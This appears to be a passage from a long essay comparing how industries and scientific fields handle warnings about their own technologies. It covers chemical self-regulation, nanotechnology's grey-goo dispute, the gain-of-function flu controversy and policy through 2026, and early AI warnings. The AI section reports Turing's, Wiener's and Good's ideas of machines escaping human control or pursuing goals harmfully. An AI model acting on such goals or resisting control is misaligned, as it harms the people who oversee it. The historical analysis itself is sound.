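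King and Lenox compare Responsible Care with a more successful scheme run by American nuclear power companies. The companies' association inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which shut one plant down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can find out what each company is doing and have no reason to protect it.

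Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Bad publicity seems to lead industries to adopt codes, but it is less effective at making companies follow them. King and Lenox offer a reason. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but chemical companies adopted their code to protect a shared reputation, which an association can improve without reducing any pollution. Scientists also share a reputation, so a field under scrutiny might try to improve public opinion of its research instead of making the research safer.

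### A borrowed word

A warning helped to make the word "nanotechnology" famous, which complicated the field's reputation from the start. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler warned of grey goo and also promised enormous wealth and much longer lives. He thought the technology was inevitable but hoped that regulation could prevent the worst outcomes.

*Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) traces what American scientists did with this idea, drawing on 16 interviews, 12 congressional hearings, 327 newspaper stories, 262 items in *Science* and 52 newsletters from Drexler's Foresight Institute. In the late 1980s the few scientists who had heard of nanotechnology thought it was science fiction. But the word was attractive, and in 1987 a British laboratory offering research funds was already using it for any work at scales between 0.1 and 100 nanometres.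 Many chemists and physicists were nanotechnologists by this definition, whether or not they were interested in Drexler's machines.

During the 1990s scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" and came to share some of Drexler's excitement. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering a new form of carbon, gave keynote speeches at two Foresight conferences and later acknowledged that Drexler had inspired his interest in the field. In 1999 he told Congress that "we are about to enter a golden new era". Biomedical research was then getting large budget increases while funding for physics and chemistry stagnated, and lobbyists saw nanotechnology as a way to correct the imbalance. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers seeking money had done "a lot of hyping way beyond Drexler". In January 2000 President Clinton announced the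 National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multibillion-dollar research programme.

Three months later Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that nanotechnology and some other technologies could wipe out humanity and that people should stop the research. The essay drew worldwide attention. In June the Foresight Institute published its safety guidelines, which most scientists dismissed.

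According to a report in *Science* that November, nanoscientists had quietly shrugged off such fears at first but had begun to fight back. Steven Block, a biophysicist at Stanford, said the research community needed "to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe".

Smalley made the main technical argument against Drexler's "assemblers", machines that would pick up atoms and put them in place. He objected that their fingers would themselves be made of atoms and therefore be too fat to fit into the tiny space where the chemistry happens. The fingers would also be sticky, he said, because they could not release a bonded atom on command. Drexler replied that assemblers, like the enzymes in living cells, would not need fingers. The two men debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003 without reaching agreement.

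By then many more people had heard of the danger. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanomachines escapes from a laboratory, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies. ETC Group discussed grey goo in a January 2003 report, and Prince Charles and others expressed concern. Scientists found it hard to convince the public that grey goo had nothing to do with their work, since they still called it nanotechnology and promised a revolution.

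### The fear of another GM

European consumers had recently turned against genetically modified food. Granqvist and Laurila argue that this made scientists realise that future funding for nanotechnology depended on public acceptance. The scientists responded to the alarm over self-copying machines partly by directing attention to risks they found more plausible, above all that nanoparticles might be toxic.

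At a congressional hearing in April 2003, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute and the futurist Ray Kurzweil testified about long-term risks, while the chemist Vicki Colvin spoke about the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment. Long-term risks took up most of the discussion. In December, the National Nanotechnology Initiative held its own workshop on social implications. No futurists took part, and the report concentrated on nanomaterials, education and unequal access to the technology.

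In Britain the connection with GM food was more direct. *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) reports that the government commissioned an inquiry from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering partly because it worried that nanotechnology would meet the same fate. The academies' working group included people from ethics, consumer protection and the environmental movement as well as scientists. It took evidence from industry and campaigners, and held workshops with members of the public, few of whom had heard of nanotechnology.

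Corporate Watch (2004), a group that campaigns against corporate power, claimed that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had hoped to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare nanotechnology safe. But the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, regulation to control exposure, and a public debate about how the technology should develop.

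This was a collective warning from recognised bodies of the field, made after government ministers had asked for one. Outside scrutiny played a much more obvious part than it did in the biologists' vote at the 1973 Gordon Conference.

The working group was much less receptive to Drexler. One of its nanoscientists told Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon that molecular manufacturing was "purely science fiction", and that talk of life and self-replication had "added a dangerous edge to perception". The scientist was just as critical of people who promised a cure for cancer. But the remark about perception shows a concern with both whether Drexler's idea was true and how it made the field look.

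Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon (2006), in *Governing at the Nanoscale*, think nanotechnology was compared with GM food too often, since GM food is a specific application and nanotechnology is a label for many different products. They interviewed ten leading figures from the GM debate about what had gone wrong. One problem was that official advisers had considered only direct risks, one crop at a time. People with wider objections, such as what GM crops would do to farming as a whole, had no official place to raise them, so they ended up fighting over the safety of individual crops.

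Scientists who wanted to avoid another GM controversy could therefore have concluded that they should discuss risk earlier, or that they should discuss more kinds of risk. The British academies tried to do both, and some of their 21 recommendations concerned social and ethical questions. But toxicity, which regulators can assess one material at a time, as they had with GM crops, received the most urgent attention.

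Even then, agreeing that nanoparticles might be dangerous was easier than acting on the risk. In June 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency held a meeting about a pilot scheme for collecting safety information on nanomaterials. According to The Scientist's *Time to regulate nanoparticle safety* (2005), the 150 people present, including industry representatives, agreed unanimously that the scheme, which was to be voluntary, should go ahead.

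Britain's environment department ran its own voluntary reporting scheme from September 2006 to September 2008. It received twelve completed responses, and one more after a round of telephone calls to find out why there were so few. The example of the ten laboratories would lead us to expect this low response. Every company benefits if the public believes that somebody is collecting safety data, but each would rather leave the paperwork to others. Some may also have feared drawing attention to their products. A royal commission later recommended making the scheme compulsory.

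### Why researchers accepted only one danger

In 2003 outsiders, including ETC Group, were raising the dangers of both toxicity and self-replication. Researchers investigated toxicity but ridiculed concerns about self-replication, so the amount of scrutiny can't explain why they responded differently.

The simplest explanation is that the evidence for toxicity was better. Toxicologists could expose cells to nanoparticles and see what happened, but nobody had an assembler to test. By 2004 neither the academies nor Drexler himself considered grey goo a pressing danger. On this view, researchers were right to work on the real danger of toxicity and ignore grey goo, which was speculative.

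But the weakness of the evidence doesn't explain why scientists waited so long to object. Smalley had dismissed the futurists' ideas in written testimony to Congress in 1999, but most researchers ignored those ideas until Joy's essay made them famous. Block also wanted the community to cut ties with certain people, which would have been unnecessary if the only problem were an error in chemistry.

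Researchers also had less to lose by acknowledging that nanoparticles might be toxic than by acknowledging the danger of self-copying machines. If nanoparticles were toxic, researchers could test them, limit people's exposure and carry on with most of their work. Admitting the problem early might even head off a general moratorium. They had no such option with self-copying machines. A chemist who made carbon nanotubes couldn't reassure anyone by promising to stop building such machines, because she wasn't building any. A warning about toxicity might therefore lower the chance of a harsh law, while a warning about self-copying machines would probably raise it.

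The danger with better evidence was also less damaging for the field to admit, so we can't tell from the history of nanotechnology how much each consideration mattered. A field that acknowledged a well-supported danger despite serious damage to its own interests would be better evidence of candour. Still, the timing of the rebuttals and the worry about perception suggest that scrutiny influenced which dangers researchers would acknowledge in their own work, as well as whether they spoke about danger at all.

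Researchers could disown a danger more easily because nobody had settled who belonged to the field. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, argues in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience* (2011) that nanotechnology was never really a new scientific field. Granqvist and Laurila found that in the early 2000s most scientists working at the nanoscale still thought of themselves as chemists, physicists or biologists. They could use the name "nanotechnology" when applying for money and still treat Drexler, who had popularised it, as an outsider. It is therefore hard to say whether his warning came from inside the field. He was an engineer helping to found the field when he gave it, but by 2003 the field's leading scientists did not regard him as a colleague.

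Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, consider the quarrel between Drexler and Smalley a missed opportunity to work together on responsible development. They fear that a similar split between people concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with its long-term risks could weaken both groups' influence on policy. That may be right, but nanotechnology is weak evidence for it. Work on toxicity went ahead despite the quarrel, and it isn't clear what Smalley could have agreed to do about machines he thought impossible.

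The quarrel did affect the Foresight Institute. It had received no money from the national programme, and its members thought this lack of funding was damaging its standing. In January 2004 Peterson told readers of its newsletter to expect more emphasis on the benefits of molecular nanotechnology. She and Drexler both believed they had to play down self-replication for people to take the institute seriously. In October 2005 the institute relaunched with a new mission, "to ensure the beneficial implementation of nanotechnology", and began to pay more attention to applications that other scientists were already working on.

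## When the researchers concerned answer back: gain-of-function research

When critics attacked their research on bird flu, virologists could not dismiss the viruses as impossible, as Smalley had dismissed Drexler's machines. Two laboratories had already made the viruses by the autumn of 2011.

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, most of them probably from birds, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each made strains that could pass through the air between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus might evolve to spread this way in nature, so that governments could watch for it and prepare. Critics replied that the researchers had created the virus everyone feared, and that somebody might release it by accident or on purpose.

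People came to call this gain-of-function research, a confusing name because virologists also use it for many experiments that pose little risk. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, finds that the ambiguity complicated American policy for a decade.

### The pause of 2012

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the strain as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press believed him. He had sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent one to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel with no power over journals, to review both. In December the board recommended publishing the findings without the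 details that might help someone misuse them.

The next month 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced their 60-day pause. Epstein reports that they wanted time to find solutions, though they still defended the research. They paused voluntarily but in response to other people's concerns about the danger, whereas Berg's committee had asked for a halt in 1974 because its own members thought the experiments might be dangerous.

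In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of one revised paper and 12 to 6 to recommend it for the other. Two of its members explain why in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015). Officials had told the board that removing details would trigger export controls and that there was no workable way to share those details only with people who needed them, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

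Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, was persuaded that the results would help public health. But he recalls in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* that he sat exhausted in an empty part of the airport afterwards, wondering what would happen if the decision turned out badly.

The pause lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they could point to new rules for such work that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was drafting and the government issued the following month. The rules required, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question and that the new virus could evolve naturally. Epstein considers the second condition the most important. If a virus would never arise in nature, research on it protects nobody, and the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory.

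The rules did not satisfy everyone, and in December 2013 more than 50 researchers asked the European Commission to examine the risks and benefits of the research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute, wrote their letter. In Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*, he said he was not against working on deadly pathogens, but that "this research is making something new". The letter was framed as a reply to the European Society for Virology, which had complained that the Dutch government was using export law to control Fouchier's results. The field was already divided six months before the accidents that made the dispute famous.

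### Three accidents and two statements

In June 2014 a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its employees to anthrax. On 1 July somebody found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. News then broke that the CDC had sent another laboratory flu samples contaminated with H5N1.

These accidents mattered because they happened at institutions that should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country, although none involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. Like the worm of 1988, they also gave people who were already worried an occasion to act. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, had been planning a meeting for weeks, and some of those he invited had been discussing the subject since 2012, according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*.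 Four of them, including Imperiale, had just lost their seats on the biosecurity board.

Some participants wanted the government to impose a moratorium, while others thought this too hostile to experiments and preferred to require a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. On 14 July they issued a statement as the Cambridge Working Group, asking for experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens to be "curtailed" until such an assessment was complete. Hundreds of scientists later added their names.

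Many virologists were upset. On a podcast that month, Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University proposed a website where scientists could reject the demand for a risk-benefit assessment. His colleague Dickson Despommier wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like" in its view of science. Paul Duprex of Boston University, who founded Scientists for Science with Racaniello and Sean Whelan of Harvard, told CIDRAP that they could either stay quiet or explain why their research mattered.

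The statement they published about two weeks later, reproduced in *Scientists For Science* (2014), was milder than the podcast. The founders wrote that they were confident research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely", and that running laboratories well was a better defence than limiting the types of experiment. They also proposed a meeting, provided that a neutral body such as a national academy organised it. They said they were united in defending public health and the reputation of microbiology.

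Both groups wanted experts to meet and discuss the risks. Imperiale and Casadevall, who had helped found the Cambridge group, later called the two positions "remarkably similar". But the Cambridge group wanted the riskiest work to wait until the risks had been assessed, while Scientists for Science wanted it to continue under the existing rules in the meantime.

### Who signed each statement

The published lists name 18 original signatories for the Cambridge Working Group and 37 founders for Scientists for Science, and nobody is on both. The lists give affiliations but not disciplines, so the table groups people by the work they were best known for. A few could reasonably go in a different row.

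| Main field | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1 | 29 |
| Other biology, including immunology and bacteriology | 5 | 8 |
| Epidemiology and public health | 7 | 0 |
| Law, ethics and non-profit organisations | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 37 |

This division resembles the one found between upstream and downstream scientists in nanotechnology, but the lists probably exaggerate it because each group began with people who already knew one another. Racaniello, Duprex and Whelan worked out their plan in conversations and e-mails, and virologists mostly know other virologists.

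It is harder to count how many founders of Scientists for Science had their own work at stake. Fouchier and Kawaoka were both founders, as were at least two others who had signed the 2012 pause, Wendy Barclay of Imperial College London and Adolfo García-Sastre of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. Imperiale told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest experiments, so most of the 37 founders can't have been doing them. But they could reasonably fear that restrictions would spread to safer work. After the government acted that autumn, one founder, Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University, had to stop all his laboratory's research on seasonal flu.

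The epidemiologists, lawyers and ethicists in the Cambridge group had no experiments to give up. Some of its laboratory scientists worked on pathogens, but none of the 18 was known for making flu viruses more contagious. In 1974, by contrast, four of the eleven people who signed Berg's letter had done the new experiments themselves. Colleagues could hardly tell them that they didn't understand the technique or had nothing to lose from a halt, but virologists could say both to much of the Cambridge group. The flu researchers, who did have such experiments to give up, had accepted restraint without giving a warning.

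Individuals did not always fit the pattern. Ian Lipkin of Columbia signed Wain-Hobson's letter in 2013 and then added his name to Scientists for Science. Terence Dermody helped to found Scientists for Science in 2014, the same year he co-wrote a paper with Imperiale and Casadevall calling for a national board to assess worrying research. Imperiale and Casadevall did not assume that the research would fail such an assessment. In a paper with Don Howard, they argued that gain-of-function experiments might be valuable enough to justify more risk.

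### Accidents, consent and unpredictable benefits

The Cambridge group began its case with the record of accidents. Its statement reported an average of more than two incidents a week with regulated pathogens in American laboratories. That figure includes germs such as anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, so it is better evidence of how often laboratories make mistakes than of how often they might start a pandemic. A contagious new flu would be far worse. According to the statement, new flu strains that established themselves in people have historically infected at least a quarter of the world's population within two years.

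Lipsitch and the bioethicist Nicholas Evans, who drafted the statement, developed an argument about consent with Meira Levinson in 2015. Laboratory safety rules mostly protect workers, who know about the danger and have chosen the job. If a pandemic virus escaped, it would threaten people who had never heard of the experiment. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts that the three proposed applying principles for research on human subjects, which go back to the Nuremberg Code. One is that an experiment should promise useful results that no other method could provide. Defenders of the research resented the comparison with Nazi medicine, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Drivers also impose risks on strangers without asking, and we accept this partly because most of us benefit and a single crash can't kill millions.

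Scientists for Science replied that pathogen researchers, unlike those who worked on recombinant DNA at the time of Asilomar in 1975, already had to follow extensive regulations. They worked in purpose-built laboratories, and safety committees and funding agencies reviewed their plans. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the research was unregulated, but a weaker one to concerns about the accidents of 2014, because the laboratories where they happened had rules too.

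The second part of the reply was that the benefits of research are often unexpected and build up over many years, so nobody can weigh them in advance. Kawaoka also cited an immediate benefit, saying his work had shown that countries should keep stocks of bird flu vaccine. Lipsitch doubted such lessons because the same change may affect a laboratory strain and a natural strain differently.

The unpredictability of research benefits is a strong reason to fund basic science in general but a weaker reason to do a particular dangerous experiment. A safer experiment may also have unexpected benefits, and without an estimate of the benefits, nobody can show that they outweigh a risk to the public.

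The risks were no easier to estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dozen laboratories do this research for ten years, and that an escaped virus would kill 10 million people. If each laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, the expected number of deaths is 12 × 10 × 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected number is 120. Almost any public-health benefit could justify 120 expected deaths, but only a very large one could justify 120,000. At a workshop in 2015, Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's calculations by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense."

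Imperiale and Casadevall accepted that the numbers were too uncertain to settle the dispute. They still wanted scientists to attempt the analysis, because working through it might lead them to design safer experiments.

### The funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. (SARS and MERS are respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Epstein describes this as a response to the summer's accidents. An agency could make an exception only for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

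The government then did much of what the Cambridge group had asked for. It commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. The National Academies held two symposia, and the biosecurity board made recommendations. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services published a new framework, and the pause ended. Under the framework, a departmental committee would review proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous, and the funding agency would make the final decision.

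As virologists had expected, the pause affected safer research too. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that his grant was on hold for a few months, although he considered his flu strain low-risk. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received some weakened bird flu viruses. University safety officers thought the viruses were a restricted type and brought the police to confiscate them. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually acknowledged that the viruses weren't dangerous, while the university says it followed the proper procedures. She has since avoided such work.

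Critics of the research were dissatisfied too. The review committee was anonymous, and The New Atlantis found no sign that it had rejected any proposal outright in its early years. One coronavirus project fell outside both the pause and the new framework. EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, ran it with NIH money and passed some of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

### After Covid-19

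Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan at the end of 2019, and nobody has established how it began. When The New Atlantis reviewed the question in early 2025, mainstream scientific opinion still favoured a natural origin, but several American agencies leaned towards a laboratory accident, with low or moderate confidence. The pandemic could influence the dispute as a salient disaster, even though nobody had shown that research caused it, because enough people believed that it had.

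In August 2020, Imperiale and Casadevall wrote in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the pandemic had supported some arguments on both sides of the debate. It had shown that the world was vulnerable to a new virus, which was a reason to study such viruses but also a reason not to create them.

Few others were so even-handed. Some prominent scientists publicly dismissed the possibility of a laboratory leak, while senior NIH officials took part in private discussions where participants acknowledged it. The public learned of those discussions more than a year later, through a lawsuit. Meanwhile, virologists faced harassment. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona told Undark that many of her colleagues had become afraid to speak in public.

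Biosafety Now, a group that demands stricter control of pathogen research, started in 2023. Richard Ebright, one of the original Cambridge signatories, was among its leaders. The Stanford health economist Jay Bhattacharya was also a leader for a time, before he became director of NIH.

In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), because it was clearer than the old guidance, though he wanted the government to tell the public more. Epstein noticed a gap in the policy, which had dropped the earlier condition that a virus must be one that could plausibly arise without the research.

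The policy had barely begun to operate when, in May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a stricter policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, while other experts thought its wording was too broad. NIH suspended 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

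The new policy followed in July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research on a biological agent that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
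- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- helping it to survive or spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

If research might produce one of these outcomes but isn't clearly in the banned class, an independent government panel must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals are affected. Those who fail to recognise and report a banned result can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Controlling privately funded research would need further legislation, although universities that take federal money must report such research.

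Lipsitch had campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, but he was less pleased with this policy than with the one from 2024. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies might implement it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording supports his concern, because earlier policies relied partly on lists of pathogens, while this one covers any agent that can cause harm, so much depends on what counts as a serious consequence for society. A footnote adds that officials should weigh the possible medical benefits but doesn't specify how much would be enough.

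Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, was harsher. She thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research, and pointed out that scientists do experiments because they can't predict the results. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

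In August 2026, NIH also proposed replacing the rules that came out of Asilomar, the recombinant DNA guidelines it had introduced nearly fifty years earlier. The new biosafety policy would cover all biological hazards (NIH, 2026).

### Did virologists lose by keeping the debate internal?

The New Atlantis argues that virologists brought the ban on themselves. They treated the acceptable level of risk as a technical question for experts, when it was a moral and political one, and they never argued forcefully for their research to the public that funded it. By the time most people heard of gain-of-function research, they associated it with a pandemic.

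There is good evidence that virologists preferred to talk among themselves. Almost everyone at the World Health Organization's 2012 meeting on the two bird flu papers was an influenza researcher, and the attendees recommended full publication. The secrecy of the later review committee, and of the early discussions about Covid-19, made it easier to suspect a cover-up.

But the dispute was also public. The bird flu papers attracted worldwide attention, and Imperiale and Casadevall recall that much of the argument in 2014 took place in the popular press. Scientists for Science put its case on a public website. The group might have persuaded more people if it had tried harder, but a wider debate in 2014, just after the accidents, could equally have brought a ban sooner.

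Asilomar is another reason to doubt the explanation. Berg chose the participants and the organisers kept moral questions off the agenda, yet molecular biologists largely kept control of their field. They had no disaster to answer for, whereas virologists faced a pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory. The molecular biologists' technique also soon promised large profits, while the benefits of the virologists' work were mostly hard to see. The result of the 2024 election also hurt virologists. If it had gone the other way, the Biden administration's policy would probably have taken effect in May 2025, and few people would now say that virologists had lost.

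Secrecy probably lost virologists trust that they needed once politicians took up the question. It is much less clear that openness would have saved the research. The moderate critics also lost control, although they had wanted more people involved from the beginning. In late 2024 a Senate bill proposed giving a board appointed by the president the power to block federally funded research on dangerous pathogens. Evans feared this would allow political interference. Ten years after he drafted the Cambridge statement, he told Undark that it might be time for his side to make peace with Scientists for Science and oppose the bill together.

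## Whether the technology seems strong enough to harm: AI from 1950 to 2015

Both sides of the dispute over bird flu accepted that a contagious strain could kill millions of people. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) did not agree that their machines could be so dangerous. From 1951 on, scientists in or close to the field said that people might lose control of intelligent machines, but AI researchers issued no collective statement of concern until 2015.

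The perceived power of a technology and the institutional maturity of its field affect warnings in opposite ways, so explaining this by calling the field immature would confuse the two. Warnings sound absurd when the technology seems weak, but leaders can meet and agree to act more easily when the field's institutions are immature. As a field ages, its technology usually gets stronger, which gives members more reason to warn, but they also find it harder to act together. A collective warning should therefore be most likely when a young field's technique suddenly starts to work.

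Molecular biologists were in that position by 1973. AI researchers in 1960 had the young field without the working technique.

| Field | Perceived power | Institutional maturity | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High | Low | Moratorium |
| AI, 1960 | Low | Low | One scientist's warning, which another rebutted |
| Self-copying nanomachines, 2000 | Low | Low | Guidelines that most scientists dismissed |
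| AI, 2009 | Low | High | A panel that reassured the public |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | High | High | Two opposing statements |
| AI, 2015 | Rising | High | An open letter, but no pause |

These ratings are rough, and anyone who knows the outcomes may rate a technology as powerful because its makers warned about it. The reasons AI researchers gave at the time for rejecting warnings are better evidence.

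### A program that beat its maker

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave two talks on BBC radio about intelligent machines. In one he called the danger that they would overtake us "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) traces how people have responded to such remarks. In 1949 Turing told *The Times* that a machine might write sonnets, though another machine would appreciate them better. The *British Medical Journal* thought he probably "did not mean this to be taken too seriously", while a Benedictine monk urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from his research. As late as 2004 the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the 1951 predictions as "comic-strip stuff".

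Turing may not have meant to warn anybody. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who were protecting their own standing, and thinks Turing hoped machines would surpass them. But Turing did notice that people had a motive to doubt that machines could think. In 1950 he answered an objection he called "heads in the sand", which was that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope they are impossible.

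A much clearer warning came from Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he pointed to an IBM program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener had two main worries. Machines work so fast that we may not understand what one is doing until it is too late to switch it off. A machine may also pursue exactly the goal we gave it and produce a result we don't want. For example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than anyone would buy. A machine that learned to fight wars by playing war games might win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend.

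Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that whatever it seems to intend is either what the programmer intended or follows from rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel was right that his program followed his rules, but this doesn't answer Wiener's objection. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by following instructions. A programmer can also decide how a program will learn without foreseeing what it will learn, as Samuel found when his own program began to beat him.

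In a 1952 article, Wiener had seen no great harm in automatic machinery. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on that article and attributes Wiener's complacency partly to his belief that computers would always be severely limited. Samuel was unsympathetic to Wiener, who he thought had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. But if Samuel was right about Wiener's earlier view, Wiener became more worried as computers became more capable, which is what we would expect if perceived power matters.

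### Powerful but obedient

If AI researchers had stayed quiet only because they thought computers were weak, the most optimistic should have been the most worried. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long feature in *Fortune*, shows little sign of this. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by that prediction. Marvin Minsky of MIT thought that in thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways. Burck reports no warning from either man.

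Samuel expected a lot from computers too. He told Burck that programs would one day instruct a machine to design and build a more powerful one. In 1965, I. J. Good considered the same possibility and concluded that it might lead to an intelligence explosion. But Samuel thought people would stay in control, because they would have to understand intelligence before they could put it into a machine.

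How powerful a machine seems therefore depends both on how capable researchers think it will be and on whether they expect to control it. Samuel was fairly optimistic that machines would become capable and completely confident that people would control them. He acknowledged one possible exception, a machine that imitated the brain's network of neurons and might act independently of people. But he thought building a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

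*Fortune* also described an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that people would hand important decisions to computers. Burck thought they made a valid point but objected that their warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". Berg's committee also relied on supposition and extrapolation in 1974, but it was extrapolating from experiments that somebody was about to do.

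Good's warning drew even less response. He wrote that the first ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. AI's main scientific society did not formally examine the idea until 2008.

The early field was small enough for its members to have acted together if they had wanted to. A few laboratories did most of the work, and American researchers depended heavily on the Defense Department for money. But Burck found that, despite the field's small size, researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" even about what they had achieved so far.

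### Failed promises

Simon's ten-year deadline passed in 1967, and no computer beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997. Other failed promises cost the field money. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government withdrew most of its support. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to cut its funding for AI. Companies then spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but the market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

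These failures affected how people received warnings as well as forecasts. Anyone who warns that machines could become dangerous has to claim that they could become powerful, and researchers had already embarrassed themselves with that claim. A funder who had paid for exaggerated promises before might take the warning as another exaggerated bid for money.

The reception of Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) offers some support for this explanation. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had been disturbed when people responded to one of his programs as if it were a sympathetic companion. He argued that computers should not do some tasks, such as psychotherapy, even if they can. He also feared that governments would use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls.

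The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, one of the few people who had opposed the Asilomar statement in 1975, was also interested in computing and reviewed the book. Lederberg (1976) wrote that the prophecies of the 1950s had been "simply wrong" and that the wiser researchers should have learned not to make such forecasts. He agreed that listening machines could make wiretapping irresistible, but pointed out they could also free millions of people from typing out other people's words. He worried that criticism like Weizenbaum's might harm researchers with more modest and achievable goals.

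John McCarthy, who had named the field and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, was much more hostile. According to Weizenbaum's *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), McCarthy attributed the book to "new left" politics in his review and warned outsiders that a struggle over jobs at MIT was behind it. Weizenbaum denied both charges. He also denied saying that computers could never reason as well as people, since he had written that he saw no way to put a limit on their intelligence.

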